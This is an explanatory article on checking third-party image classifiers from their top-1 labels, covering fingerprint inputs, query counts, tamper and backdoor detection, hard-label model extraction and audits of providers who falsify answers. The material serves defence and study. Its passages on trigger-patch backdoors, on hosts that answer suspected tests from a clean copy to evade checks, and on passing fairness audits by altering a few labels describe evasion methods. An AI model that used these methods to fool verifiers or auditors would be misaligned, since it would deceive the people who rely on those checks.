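# Verifying third-party machine-learning models from their top-1 predictions

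## What the verifier sees, and whom it must trust

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sound file, to one class from a fixed list. Organisations that train classifiers often pay another company to run them, and companies that need a classifier often buy one ready-made or send queries to somebody else's. In each case, one party depends on a model it cannot inspect. It can send inputs and read the answers, but each answer may be only a single label, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "loan refused". Verification from top-1 predictions uses these labels to find out whether the model is still the one its maker uploaded, who owns it, how accurate it is, or whether somebody has hidden an unwanted behaviour in it.

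The owner trains the model, the provider runs it and answers queries, and the verifier checks it. The verifier can be the owner, a user or an outside auditor, and how useful a set of labels is as evidence depends a good deal on which of them is checking.

### From scores to one label

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function usually turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program then returns the class with the highest score. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) writes this label as arg max F(x), where F(x) is the list of logits for the input x, and breaks ties by choosing the class with the lowest index.

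Returning only the top-1 label discards most of what the network computed. Suppose the verifier holds a reference model, a trusted copy of the original, which gives three classes the scores (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for some image. The provider's model gives the same image (0.51, 0.39, 0.10), so the top class's lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.12. But both models return the first class, so a verifier that receives only labels cannot detect the difference from this image.

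With C classes, one answer also conveys at most log2 C bits on average, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes and just under 10 for a thousand. It reaches that maximum only if the verifier thought every class equally likely beforehand. A verifier with a reference model already knows which label to expect. If it is 99% sure that the provider's model will agree, checking provides only about 0.08 bits on average, compared with a full bit for an input on which agreement and disagreement are equally likely. This explains the interest in fingerprints, which are inputs crafted so that their labels will probably change if the model changes, and stored with their original labels.

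How much this ceiling matters depends on the verifier's aim. VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has 138,357,544 parameters (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019, *TamperNN*). If each could be any 32-bit number, a verifier would need more than 440 million answers from a thousand-class model to determine them all. Detecting that someone has changed the model may take only one answer, if the change altered the model's top-1 prediction for that input.

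No number of labels determines the scores completely. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged. Doubling the logits, for example, makes the model much more confident on most inputs, turning scores of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) into roughly (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

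Many labels on well-chosen inputs can together reveal a great deal about a model, even though each reveals very little. In the same paper, Ito and his co-authors recovered whole networks from labels alone. They trained small fully connected networks (16 units wide, with four or six hidden layers) on images of digits and clothing, then rebuilt copies whose labels agreed with the originals' on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Their attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and faces a model that runs in high-precision arithmetic. These conditions favor the attacker, and the method may not scale. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block such an attack, and that finding an input that makes the neuron inactive becomes exponentially harder with depth.

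### Levels of access

Papers classify verifiers and attackers by what they can see of the model. A verifier with top-1 access, also called label-only or hard-label access, sends inputs and receives only the predicted label. A verifier with score access also receives the class probabilities or logits. A verifier with white-box access can read the weights, and can therefore compute any of the network's intermediate values as well as its output.

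*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, further divides score access by whether the service returns scores for all classes or only for the top few. Even one score helps the verifier. In the example above, the verifier would have detected the change if the service had returned "first class, 0.51" instead of the expected 0.60.

Sources differ on how common pure top-1 access is. Suya and his co-authors think that most real prediction services return scores for a few likely classes, and cite commercial image-recognition services, one of which returns scores for up to 200 classes. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, assume that deployed models often return only the top label. A verifier should probably be ready for top-1 access as the hard case, without assuming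 that it is the usual one. Le Merrer and Trédan choose this setting because a check that works on labels alone also works when scores are returned. They add that providers have a reason to withhold probabilities, which attackers have used to steal models.

White-box access matters mainly because it provides gradients. A gradient measures how fast a chosen score rises or falls as each pixel of an image changes. Anyone with the weights can compute it in one backward pass through the network and then change the image in whichever direction is most useful. A label has no useful gradient because it stays constant as the pixels change, until it jumps to a different label.

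The top-1 label changes at the decision boundary, which Le Merrer and Trédan define as the set of inputs at which at least two classes tie for the highest probability. An input with scores of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) is on the boundary, but one with scores of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) is not, because its tie is for second place. A verifier with top-1 access can find the boundary by moving an input step by step until its label changes, and can estimate a gradient by testing many small random changes near that point. Suya and colleagues list a family of attacks that work this way. These estimates use up queries, however, and require an input close to the boundary.

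### When two models differ in their labels

Le Merrer and Trédan give the formal limit of all label-based checking. Write M(x) for the label that model M assigns to input x. Two models M and M′ can be distinguished through top-1 access if and only if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for some input x. If there is no such input, no set of queries can distinguish them, however different their weights. The model with doubled logits, for example, can be told apart from the original by comparing weight files but not by comparing labels.

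The definition requires only that such an input exist, but a verifier has to find one. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore also define the difference between two models on a finite set of inputs, as the share of those inputs that the models label differently. When one model is the reference and the other is the deployed model, this share is the flip rate. The flip rate can be zero on one set of inputs and high on another.

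Their own experiments include an example of each difficulty. They took a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and set every weight below a threshold to zero, which is a crude form of compression. At a threshold of 0.003, the weights had changed, but accuracy on the 10,000 test images stayed at 0.9849, and they found no input whose label had changed. At 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02%, a net loss of about two images, so the labels of at least a couple of inputs had changed, but the queries their algorithms picked missed them. The verifier can't distinguish the two cases, because every answer matches in both.

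Compression of this kind is one form of tampering, which means any unauthorised change to the deployed model. A more worrying form is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes the model give an attacker's chosen label whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, write the triggered input as (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ, where x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with the value 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker is pasting a small patch onto the image. In one of their tests, a patch of four by four pixels, at most 1.6% of the image, produced the attacker's label 99.87% of the time.

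A clean model and its backdoored twin are therefore easy to distinguish in the formal sense, since any image with the patch on it will probably reveal the difference. But only the attacker knows the patch, and on ordinary inputs (the kind of data the model normally receives) the flip rate may be close to zero. A distinguishing input is of little use to a verifier who cannot construct it, and this gap between the inputs that exist and those the verifier can find recurs in nearly every method.

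### An owner checking a host

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the arrangement most favourable to the verifier. A customer uploads a model to a cloud platform and keeps the original as a reference. The customer can therefore compute the right answer to any query in advance, and only has to check whether the model in the cloud is still the same.

A customer cannot reliably verify a hosted model by asking the platform for its hash, because the platform computes the hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, which is why software distributors publish one. But a dishonest host can keep the original file and hash that, or send back the string the customer expects. The host may also have a motive to substitute a smaller model to save space. He et al. cite compression that shrinks VGG-16 by a factor of 49 for a loss of only 0.33% in accuracy,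 a change few customers would notice in ordinary use.

They consider three possible attackers: someone who alters the model on its way to the cloud, an intruder who replaces it in storage, and the host itself. They assume that the host faithfully runs whatever model it has stored, and rely on secure hardware to protect execution. Under that assumption, every answer comes from the deployed model, whether or not it has been altered.

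*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that the verifier cannot trust. The provider reads each incoming query, decides how to process it and chooses what to send back. It has white-box access to the hosted model and may have kept a copy of the original, which would let it answer suspected tests from the copy and all other queries from the altered model. The verifier must therefore rely only on its own machines and the secrecy of its stored fingerprints. This setting is much more demanding than one where an intruder has swapped a file in storage and never sees a query, so results for that intruder may not hold for the provider.

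Users of the service may also want to check it, but they have no reference model. *PublicCheck* (2022) calls this public verification, in contrast to private schemes that assume an honest provider and access to the weights. Users need someone to supply test inputs and the correct labels. Bai and his co-authors use a third party that stores the fingerprints and hands them out. Users must trust it to keep the right labels and, as far as possible, to keep the fingerprints from the provider. Because any user might pass the fingerprints on, the same paper allows for some leaks.

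### A buyer checking a vendor's model

Guo and his co-authors consider a defender in a worse position, who obtains a model that somebody else trained, perhaps from an online marketplace or inside a device. There may never have been a clean version of it. Without a reference model there are no expected labels to compare against, so the flip rate is undefined. The defender has top-1 access and 40 correctly labelled images per class, or 400 for a ten-class problem, and must use these to decide whether the model contains a backdoor and which class the attacker was targeting.

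In this threat model, the attacker is whoever controlled the training data. It can plant any number of poisoned examples, but after training ends it does not read the buyer's queries or edit the replies. That assumption is reasonable when the model runs on the buyer's own device, even if the device hides the weights. It is less reasonable when the vendor also hosts the model, because the vendor then has every power of the dishonest host described above.

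### An auditor checking a service

A regulator's auditor usually cares less about whether the model has changed than about a property of the service, such as its error rate or its treatment of different groups. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) study an auditor who sees only the answers and knows nothing about the model. The provider typically knows an audit is under way, and it can return labels its model never produced.

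A provider may need to falsify very few labels to pass a fairness audit. Suppose the audit of a yes-or-no classifier measures the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a "yes". With 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves that group's share by 1/200, or 0.005, so a provider whose gap exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01 can pass by changing two answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) makes a stronger, general claim that if the auditor can query only one interface and the provider knows the queries and the measure, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the threshold. The audit therefore certifies only the interface, and users may be getting answers from a different system.

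Auditors need a substitute for the missing reference model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses a set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect for the task, and a list of answers is suspicious if none of these models would produce it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) instead assumes that the platform commits to each answer and cannot give a different one if the auditor repeats the query. Each answer then rules out the models that disagree with it, although the answers themselves may still be false. An auditor with legal powers can also impose a procedure on the provider, which a buyer or an ordinary user generally cannot do.

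### Preparing a test and running it

The phrase "label-only verification" is ambiguous, because a verifier may have one kind of access when preparing a test and another when running it. Le Merrer and Trédan list what each of their algorithms requires from the original model and from the remote one. All of them need only labels from the remote model, but their requirements for the original range from just the input format to its weights and architecture.

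IBSF, the method of Bai et al., requires white-box access to the original network because it crafts fingerprints by following gradients through the network towards a decision boundary. To run the test, the verifier sends the fingerprint images to the provider and compares the returned labels with the stored ones. A party without access to the original could run this test with fingerprints obtained from someone else, but could not make new ones.

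PublicCheck prepares its fingerprints through queries alone. Bai and colleagues see almost no practical benefit in this, because the owner has the weights and can make the fingerprints or delegate the task. They also warn that if the verifier prepares its test by querying a running service, the model behind it may already be compromised, and the stored labels will then be those of the altered model. Their objection seems right wherever the owner is willing to help. A user without the owner's help has no better option, but the test can then show at most that the model has not changed since the fingerprints were prepared.

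Guo's buyer has no original model and prepares with only clean images. The method, AEVA, chooses its queries based on earlier answers, so it relies on labels throughout. IBSF and AEVA both need only top-1 labels from the model under test, but IBSF also requires a trusted white-box original, and AEVA requires 40 labelled images per class. Their detection rates can't be compared without noting these requirements. IBSF also looks for any change to a known model, while AEVA looks for a backdoor in an unknown one.

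## The case that a few labels can expose a changed model

A verifier with a reference model needs only one differing label to show that the deployed model has changed. If the original always gives the same input the same label, as Le Merrer and Trédan assume, a different label can only come from a different model. The verifier only has to choose a few inputs whose labels will probably change, however the attacker altered the weights. It doesn't have to measure the change or know what the attacker wanted.

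Le Merrer and Trédan set out this argument in March 2019 and presented the problem as new. Zecheng He and colleagues had tested detection from top-1 labels seven months earlier, but only as the hardest of several output formats, while Le Merrer and Trédan built their whole method around labels. They look for small sets of inputs because they think nobody is likely to find the ideal, a single input whose label changes under every possible attack. They judge a set by the number of queries it requires and by its sensitivity, the chance that at least one label changes.

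### How many queries a verifier needs

Let p be the flip rate, here the chance that a test input gets a different label from the deployed model. The input keeps its old label with probability 1 − p. If inputs flip independently of one another, all s of them keep their labels with probability (1 − p)^s, and the verifier misses the change. The chance of detecting it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^s.

For this to be at least c, (1 − p)^s must be at most 1 − c. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

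s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

To detect a change with 99% confidence, the verifier needs 7 queries if the flip rate p is 0.5 (6.64 rounded up) and 459 if it is 0.01 (458.2 rounded up). Le Merrer and Trédan round down to 6 and 458, which gives slightly less than 99% confidence (six queries at p = 0.5 detect the change 98.4% of the time). When p is small, the verifier needs about 4.6/p queries, so using inputs whose labels flip ten times as often cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

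The 99% is the chance of catching a change that flips labels at the assumed rate. It is not the probability that a passing model is unchanged, because a change may flip labels far less often than the verifier assumed.

A verifier who is reluctant to act on one flip can wait for more. Hoque and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate how many queries are needed to see ten. At a flip rate of about 7%, a verifier needs 42 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, and 221 for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten.

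Assuming that fingerprints are independent can overestimate or underestimate how often a set of them detects a change. If a verifier makes ten fingerprints by nudging one photograph towards the same stretch of the decision boundary, they will probably all flip or all stay the same, so ten queries detect little more than one would. Well-chosen inputs can instead detect changes that the others miss. He et al. select sets of fingerprints that together activate as many different neurons as possible. When they compressed an image classifier from 32-bit to 8-bit weights, one such fingerprint detected the change 50.29% of the time. Three independent fingerprints with that success rate would reach 87.7%, but theirs reached 95.23%. The independence formula was more accurate for fingerprints picked at random in a test on an altered traffic-sign classifier. One fingerprint succeeded about 73% of the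 time, which predicts 92.5% for two, and they measured 92.9%.

The flip rate also depends on what the attacker did, which the verifier doesn't know in advance. Hoque and colleagues made 30 altered versions of each of nine classifiers, using six kinds of change. Ordinary inputs flipped 7.09% of the time on average, but the rate was 21.09% for storing the weights at lower precision and only 0.24% for retraining the last layer. A verifier who used the average in the formula would send 63 queries, expecting to detect 99% of changes. Those queries would detect a retrained last layer only about 14% of the time, and across all six kinds of change they would detect at most 72%. A verifier should therefore use the flip rate of the subtlest change it wants to catch, which may require thousands of ordinary inputs.

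### Why some inputs flip before others

The margin of an input is the gap between its two highest scores. A small change to the weights usually moves the scores slightly, which is enough to change the label only if the margin is small. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses the margin to bound how far the weights can move before the label changes.

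*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives this idea a simple formula. It concerns reward models, which judge which of two answers is better, and quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits. The formula treats quantization as adding random noise of typical size σ to the margin m, so that

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input exactly on the boundary has m = 0 and flips half the time. The chance falls to 16% at a margin of one σ, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below two σ.

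Image classifiers behave similarly under mild changes. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) set aside the 200 training images on which ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had the smallest margins. He then converted the model to 8-bit form with software intended for phones. The conversion changed the model's labels for 51 of those images, compared with 10 of 200 random images. If the flips were independent, ten queries would detect the conversion about 95% of the time with the low-margin images and 40% with the random ones. With all 200 queries, either set would almost certainly detect it, so choosing inputs well matters most when queries are few. The pattern was weaker for two smaller networks whose accuracy collapsed on conversion, because confident predictions flipped too, but a verifier can detect damage on that scale with almost any inputs.

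The same idea applies to language models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, including Le Merrer and Trédan, test them with prompts for which two or more next tokens are tied as the most likely.

### Four ways to choose the inputs

Le Merrer and Trédan compare four algorithms for choosing the test inputs.

SM, short for strawman, is the baseline. It picks random images from the test set, so it needs only ordinary inputs.

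GRID needs only the input format. It sets each pixel to 0 or 1 at random, producing images that look like static. The owner who trains a model and the attacker who alters it both want to preserve accuracy on real data. Little constrains the decision boundaries elsewhere, so Le Merrer and Trédan expected tampering to move them more in regions far from the data.

WGHT needs the original weights. It labels the whole test set, adds a random number between −ε and ε to every weight, labels the set again and keeps the images whose labels changed. Images sensitive to random noise may also be sensitive to a real attack. For two of the three networks in the main experiment, ε was 0.07, and the noise changed the labels of just over 100 of the 10,000 test images.

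BADV, short for boundary adversarial examples, needs the architecture as well, because it computes gradients. It uses the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique for fooling classifiers, which replaces an image x with

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

J is the training loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The formula moves every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. An attacker who wants to fool the network on most images chooses a large ε, and an ε of 0.25 makes it misclassify 97.5% of the MNIST test set. BADV starts with a small ε and raises it only until enough images have changed label. These images have only just crossed the boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary may return them to their original side. Values of ε between 0.04 and 0.14 gave at least 200 such images for each network.

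### What happened on handwritten digits

The main experiment used three small MNIST networks (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent), with accuracies from 98.5% to 99.3%. Le Merrer and Trédan altered each network in four ways. They quantized the weights to 8 bits, set small weights to zero (which they call flooring), retrained the network briefly on 300 images, and embedded a watermark, which consists of planted responses that an owner can later use to prove ownership. No change reduced accuracy by more than 1.33 percentage points, and quantization slightly improved one network's accuracy. They ran each 100-input test ten times.

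The top-1 labels of SM's test images changed at rates below 0.02 in every case. At a rate of 0.02, a verifier would need 228 queries to detect a changed model with 99% confidence. For two of the quantized networks, 100 test images did not reveal the change.

The other three algorithms did much better. BADV was the best on average, with flip rates of 0.791 for flooring and 0.86 for watermarking on the recurrent network. At 0.86, three queries are enough for 99% confidence. GRID came second overall, although it uses no information about the model. About half of WGHT's images flipped when the fully connected network was retrained, compared with one in a hundred for SM, but WGHT did poorly on the recurrent network.

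The figure of 0.86 may overstate how well BADV works in general. The watermarking method retrains the network on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it) until it gives them their original labels again. BADV's fingerprints are also adversarial examples, so watermarking moves the decision boundary in the direction that changes their labels. Flooring has no such connection with BADV, so the rate of 0.791 is more convincing.

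Le Merrer and Trédan tested a backdoor separately, comparing only SM and GRID. They used public code that trains a convolutional MNIST network and then plants a backdoor in one of two ways. With the first version, the labels of GRID's images flipped at a rate of 0.456 and those of ordinary test images at 0.052. With ten queries, these rates give detection chances of 99.8% and 42%. The second version gave almost the same rates.

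Neither algorithm needed to know the trigger to expose the backdoored copy from its labels, because planting the trojan had also changed the model's behavior on other inputs. But 0.456 is not a rate to expect for backdoors in general. A more careful attacker might change the model's other behavior less. This network was only 94% accurate before the attack, which is poor for MNIST, and it may have had unusually many images near the decision boundary.

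### Larger networks

Le Merrer and Trédan then tested five well-known image networks, with 4 to 144 million parameters, on 10,000 photographs of faces. The networks had not learned to recognize the people in the photographs, but the verifier only needs the original network to label each photograph consistently, even if the label is wrong.

At the lowest flooring threshold, 0.00001, neither SM nor WGHT detected the change in any network. At the next threshold, only WGHT detected it. At higher thresholds both did, but the labels of WGHT's images always flipped more often, by up to 15 times on the VGG19 network. The advantage of chosen inputs therefore also held for much larger models.

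This evidence is narrower than the MNIST results because it covers only one kind of tampering and leaves out GRID and BADV, the two strongest algorithms on the small networks. He and colleagues provide some evidence on backdoors in large models. Their fingerprints detected a trojan in a 16-layer face-recognition network from top-1 labels 94.1% of the time with one query and 99.8% with two. But when Hoque and colleagues ran the published version of that method on other networks, the fingerprints' labels flipped 30.61% of the time for backdoors and 0.01% for a retrained last layer. Reaching 99% confidence still takes only 13 queries at the first rate, but about 46,000 at the second. A verifier should measure flip rates on altered copies of its own model before relying on a short test.

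### When the weights change and the labels do not

Le Merrer and Trédan floored the fully connected MNIST network at gradually increasing thresholds to see where their method stops working. For the mildest detectable changes, SM's flip rate ranged from 0.0001 to about 0.005 and WGHT's from 0.01 to 0.1, so WGHT needed roughly a hundredth as many queries. At a threshold of 0.003, accuracy stayed the same and they found no changed label.

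Equal accuracy doesn't prove that every label stayed the same, because new errors can cancel out corrected ones. In another of Rane's conversions of ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points on 7,854 images, although 4.07% of the labels changed. The converted model made 114 new errors and corrected 102 old ones, and about 100 other images went from one wrong label to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports a similar balance in compressed language models and attributes it partly to the smaller margins of wrong answers, which make them change more often. Le Merrer and Trédan found no changed label at 0.003, which is stronger evidence than the matching accuracy but covers only the inputs they tried.

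Some changes to a model's weights don't change its label for any input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two that work in every fully connected network built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first reorders the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1166 possible orders, and the network computes the same function with any of them. The second multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, if a neuron has an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and no bias, an input of 1 contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the next layer. Changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 also gives 6, and a negative input gives zero in both cases.

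Reordering neurons preserves the output with any activation function, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling generally doesn't for functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) observes that if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the output either. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), nobody has a complete account of when other such changes exist.

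A better algorithm for choosing inputs cannot detect these changes. Suppose the original and altered models agree on every input. The verifier's first query gets the same answer from both, so the verifier has the same information when it chooses its second query, and so on. Its final records of the two models are identical, so any rule would raise an alarm equally often for both. Returning scores wouldn't help detect reordered or rescaled neurons, because those changes leave the scores the same too.

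Other changes go unnoticed only because of the inputs the verifier uses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes changes to the first layer's weights that have no effect on a given set of data. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are zero in every image. Weights attached to those pixels multiply zero, so an attacker can change them without affecting the label of any digit in the set. SM and WGHT, which use unmodified test images, would never detect these changes. GRID might, because it sets about half of those pixels to 1.

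The network floored at 0.003 could belong to either group. Setting weights to zero usually shifts the scores a little, so at least one image probably changes label. But the MNIST format allows 256^784 different images, or about 10^1888, too many for any verifier to try. If no label changes anywhere, a user who receives only labels loses nothing. Even then, the host may be cheating an owner who pays it to run the full model, and the owner cannot prove this from labels.

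## How sensitive test inputs are made

BADV, the strongest algorithm in Le Merrer and Trédan's tests, changes an image until it has only just crossed the decision boundary. Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting (SSF), PublicCheck, IBSF, MiSentry and SDBF also produce inputs whose labels will probably flip if the model changes. All five can test a model using only its top-1 labels, but SSF, IBSF, MiSentry and SDBF need white-box access to the original model to prepare the inputs. PublicCheck can prepare them with only the original's labels and a sample of images like those in its training data.

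### Inputs that react to the weights

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the conference version of VerIDeep, look for inputs whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. Write f(W, x) for the list of outputs that a network with weights W gives for input x. If an attacker changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the i-th output changes by about

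(∂fᵢ/∂W) · Δw.

The gradient ∂fᵢ/∂W measures how fast the output changes as each weight changes, rather than each pixel. The verifier can compute it but does not know Δw. If every direction of change is equally likely, though, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. SSF therefore searches for an input with a large value of

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖².

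The search starts from an ordinary image. SSF computes how S changes with each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases S, and resets any pixel that has left the valid range. It repeats these steps up to 1,000 times, or until the image differs from the original by more than a fixed limit. One fingerprint took an average of 3.2 seconds to generate on the graphics card that He and his co-authors used.

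They calculated S from only the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changes that layer. But CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, a public toolkit for testing integrity checks, includes a form of tampering that freezes the last layers, leaving their weights unchanged.

A large S also means only that the scores will move, and the label may stay the same. Consider a network with two classes, where p is the probability of the first class and h is the list of activations that enter the last layer. If the outputs are probabilities, the formula for the last layer becomes

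S = 4p²(1 − p)²(‖h‖² + 1).

For a given h, S is largest at the decision boundary, p = 0.5. But the search can also increase S by making h longer. An input with p = 0.9 has about the same S as an input on the boundary if its squared activation length is eight times as large, although its label is less likely to flip.

If a neuron outputs zero for some input, the weights leading out of it are multiplied by zero, so changing them does not affect the result. SSF therefore selects sets of fingerprints that together activate many neurons. It starts with the fingerprint that activates the most neurons in a pool of candidates (500 in the main tests), then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. This greedy search does not always find the best set, but it is fast.

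He et al. also tested services that return probabilities or several top labels, but in their main results they count a detection only when the top-1 label changes. Eight fingerprints detected a compressed image classifier 99.96% of the time. When an attacker had altered a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs, one fingerprint detected the change in 87.7% of trials, or 97.8% if the altered classifier specifically read stop signs as 100 km/h signs.

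A separate test compared output formats on the face-recognition network with a trojan. With one fingerprint, the miss rate was 5.93% when the service returned only the top-1 label, 0.43% when it also returned that label's probability to two decimal places, and 0.00% when it returned the top three labels without probabilities. The claim that fewer than three fingerprints are enough therefore depends on these more detailed outputs, while the detection rate of over 99.95% with fewer than ten fingerprints holds for top-1 labels.

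A verifier needed fewer fingerprints than ordinary images, but the difference depended on the attack. To miss the 100 km/h attack no more than once in 100 million trials, it needed 3 fingerprints or 309 ordinary images. For compression, it needed 31 fingerprints or 502 ordinary images. The compression results are not entirely consistent, because the same comparison gives 18 fingerprints as the number needed for a miss rate of 0.1%, although eight fingerprints had a miss rate of only 0.04%.

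### Finding the boundary from labels

Gradients are unavailable if the owner does not share the weights or supplies the model as a sealed executable file. Some classifiers don't have gradients at all. *PublicCheck* handles these cases with an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One compresses an image into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and the other rebuilds the image from the code. A trusted server trains the autoencoder once, on images from the same distribution as the classifier's training data.

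To make a fingerprint, PublicCheck encodes an image x as a code z and adds random noise to get a nearby code z′. It then decodes z′ into a new image x′ and gets the classifier's label for x′. By varying the noise, it can find where the label changes. Images near that point become candidates. PublicCheck discards any that do not look smooth enough and stores the rest with their labels.

Changing the code rather than the pixels gives some control over what changes in the image. Training encourages each part of the code to control one attribute, so a small change might alter the slant of a handwritten digit instead of adding noise across the image. A code of 20 numbers is enough for digits, but photographs need much longer codes. The changes are sometimes visible. Bai and colleagues show a PublicCheck image of a wolf with a distorted eye, whereas SSF and IBSF change the same photographs almost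 invisibly.

Using only labels also limits how close the fingerprints get to the boundary. The verifier knows only that the boundary lies between two images with different labels, so large steps between images leave large margins. A gradient-based method can compute the margin directly and keep reducing it.

*PublicCheck* reports 100% detection of the attacks it covers with fewer than ten queries, and about seven were usually enough. By the query formula, seven independent queries give 99% confidence only if the flip rate is at least 48%, so the attacks tested must have moved the decision boundary enough to flip roughly half the fingerprints.

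### Ties among many classes

An input near an ordinary part of the decision boundary has nearly equal scores for its top two classes. Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting (IBSF) searches for inputs where K classes tie, and K can be as large as the total number of classes, C.

Bai and colleagues begin with an ordinary image and, by default, select the K classes to which the original model gives the highest probabilities. Let yᵢ be the probability of class i. IBSF tries to maximize the partial entropy of the selected classes,

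H = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where the sum covers those K classes only. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Using natural logarithms, three classes with probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) have an entropy of 0.39, and three with equal probabilities have 1.10, or log 3.

The search uses projected gradient ascent:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip_ε(xₖ + η∇H(xₖ)).

Here k counts the steps, ∇H is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. Each step changes the image to make the probabilities of the selected classes more equal. Clip_ε then keeps the image within ε of the original, so that the change is hard to see.

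Two earlier methods cited by Bai et al., AID (2021) and Decision-based Fragile Watermarking (2023), already tied classes by pushing all of them towards equal scores. IBSF adds the choice of K, a different objective, and a proof that a larger K makes fingerprints more sensitive.

IBSF also needs less computation than SSF. S is a sum of squared gradients, so SSF must differentiate those gradients again to find how to change the pixels, while IBSF differentiates the probabilities only once. For a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Bai and his co-authors measured 3.9 seconds per fingerprint for IBSF, 17.1 for PublicCheck and 141.4 for SSF.

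### Does the entropy proof work?

The proof defines the sensitivity of an input as the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after tampering, averaged over possible changes. If tampering changes yᵢ to yᵢ + Δyᵢ, the sensitivity is

S(x) = E[−Σ (yᵢ + Δyᵢ) log yᵢ],

where E means the average. Bai and his co-authors assume that tampering is equally likely to move the local boundary in any direction. They take this to mean that the average of each Δyᵢ is zero. The Δyᵢ terms then disappear, leaving

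S(x) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

which is the entropy of the original probabilities. At a tie between K classes, each probability is 1/K and the rest are zero, so the sum is K × (1/K) × log K = log K. This is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. It is largest when all C classes tie.

The algebra is correct, but cross-entropy is the wrong measure of change. If nobody tampers with the model, every Δyᵢ is zero, yet the sensitivity is still log K, or 2.30 for a ten-way tie. Tiny and drastic changes also get the same value if each averages out to zero. The proof shows only that an input has higher entropy when more classes tie, which is true by definition. It doesn't show that the input's output will change more.

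Cross-entropy is the sum of two parts, the entropy of the new probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The divergence is a better measure of change. Suppose tampering adds a small amount of independent random noise with variance σ² to the logits of K tied classes, and the other classes remain negligible. The average divergence is then approximately

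σ²(K − 1)/(2K).

Under these assumptions, the expected change is zero without noise. With noise, it rises from 0.25σ² at K = 2 to 0.45σ² at K = 10 and never exceeds 0.5σ². More ties increase it, but with strongly diminishing returns, whereas log K grows without limit.

For a verifier that sees only top-1 predictions, the chance that the label flips matters more than either measure. If K classes tie exactly and each score gets independent noise of the same size, each class is equally likely to rank first. The stored label then stays the same with probability 1/K and flips with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

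A larger K can help even when the noise is not evenly spread. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker raises the score of one, chosen at random. A two-way tie flips only if that class is the other member of the tie, which happens one time in ten, while a ten-way tie flips nine times in ten. So Bai and colleagues' conclusion is probably right for many kinds of tampering, although their proof does not establish it.

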